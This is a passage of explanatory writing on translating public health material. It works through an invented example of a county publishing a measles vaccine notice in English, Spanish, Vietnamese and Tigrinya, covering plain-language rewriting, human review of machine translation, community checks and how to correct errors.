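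Lopez Vera argues for shared responsibility. Health organisations would be responsible for the software they buy and how staff use it, software companies would be open about their products' limits and how they handle data, and regulators and accrediting bodies would set minimum standards and arrange independent audits. This would help prevent errors but would not settle who pays an injured patient.

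### A measles notice in three languages

In this invented example, measles reaches a county, and the health department wants to publish a vaccine notice in English, Spanish, Vietnamese and Tigrinya within two days. Someone wrote the English version in a hurry, so the first step is to fix it.

| Hurried draft | Rewritten English | Reason for the change |
|--|--|--|
| "MMR shots are not required." | "You can choose whether to have the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. We recommend it." | "Required" can become "necessary", and "shot" has other meanings |
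| "Hold if pregnant." | "If you are pregnant, wait until after your baby is born to have this vaccine." | "Hold" can become "keep"; the new sentence also has no "not" to lose |
| "Available at all PODs at no cost." | "The vaccine is free. You can get it at these three places." | POD means "point of dispensing", which few readers know |
| "Symptomatic individuals should call ahead." | "If you have a fever and a rash, call us before you go to a clinic." | The draft does not name the symptoms |

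The next table lists the steps and the basis for each. "Experiment" means that researchers have tested a similar step, though not necessarily in these three languages.

| Step | What the county does | Basis |
|--|--|--|
| Plain source text | Uses short sentences and spells out abbreviations | Judgement; experiments support it mainly for known errors |
| Glossary | Agrees on the words for measles, MMR and booster in each language | Judgement |
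| Human review | Has a qualified translator correct any machine draft | Law; experiments support post-editing in Spanish |
| Sentence-by-sentence comparison | Has the translator check each sentence against the English | Judgement |
| Community check | Asks a few speakers of each language what they would do after reading the notice | Judgement |
| English alongside | Prints matching, numbered paragraphs in both languages | Judgement |
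| Notice of free language help | Adds it in English and at least 15 other languages | Law, for communications related to a public health emergency |
| Dated updates | Puts the same date and version number on every language | Judgement |
| Error reporting | Gives a contact and names someone who can take the notice down | Mostly judgement; law requires a grievance procedure if there are 15 or more employees |

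The notice of free help appears in the 15 languages most common among people in the state with limited English, which may not include Tigrinya. The county should add Tigrinya anyway, since it knows it has Tigrinya readers.

For Spanish, a machine draft followed by post-editing should work well, as it did for hospital instructions in the 2025 test by Brewster and colleagues. The glossary should give "triple viral" and "SRP" together, because readers may know the MMR vaccine by either name.

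The same procedure is reasonable for Vietnamese, though that test did not include it. The translator also has to choose a word for "you". "Quý vị", a polite form of address to a group, suits a public notice and does not require the translator to guess the reader's age or standing.

The county should start with Tigrinya, since finding a translator may take most of the two days. Google Translate has made such serious errors in Tigrinya that a professional may prefer to translate directly from the English. The translator should agree on the medical terms with a nurse or doctor who speaks Tigrinya, if the county can find one. The county may save time by asking another health department for a measles notice already translated into Tigrinya, but someone would still have to check the local details and the date.

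If no translator is available in time, the county could ask a qualified telephone interpreter to read the English notice aloud in Tigrinya and publish the recording. The interpreter can ask what a sentence means, and people who don't read Tigrinya well can listen too. Publishing the raw machine translation would probably break the federal rule, and a wrong instruction about pregnancy could be worse than a delay, though some would defend it because it is faster and people need to know about the outbreak tonight. The county can publish the address, opening hours and telephone number immediately in numerals and English.

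For the community check, staff should ask readers what someone should do, rather than whether the notice is clear. Readers may say it is clear out of politeness, but they need to understand the text to answer "Your sister is pregnant. Should she have this vaccine now?" Three or four readers per language won't find every error, but they may spot an unfamiliar word or an insulting tone that the translator missed. Washington State's measles campaign worked with community organisations in a similar way, though nobody has measured how many errors this prevents. The readers should not replace the qualified translator, since someone can understand a notice perfectly without knowing that it contradicts the English.

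The translator should also check the finished poster and web page. A designer who can't read Tigrinya could cut off a line or paste the Vietnamese under the wrong heading. Numbered paragraphs make these mistakes easier to see, and they let a pharmacist who reads only English find the sentence a patient is pointing to.

The county should publish fixed text on its website and switch off the automatic translation menu for that page. If the advice changes, for example to allow an early dose for babies, staff should send the changed sentence to all three translators at once. Until a new translation is ready, staff can put a short approved message at the top of the old one, with the date and a phone number. If the old advice has become dangerous, they should remove it.

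Each version should include an invitation, in the reader's own language, to report mistakes. The person who answers needs access to an interpreter and the authority to take the page down the same day. For example, if a caller says that the Vietnamese notice tells pregnant women to have the vaccine now, staff should remove that version before asking the translator about it. They should then keep a copy of the faulty text, contact the clinics and community groups that received it, and publish a correction that states plainly what was wrong, because some readers will have saved a photograph of the original.
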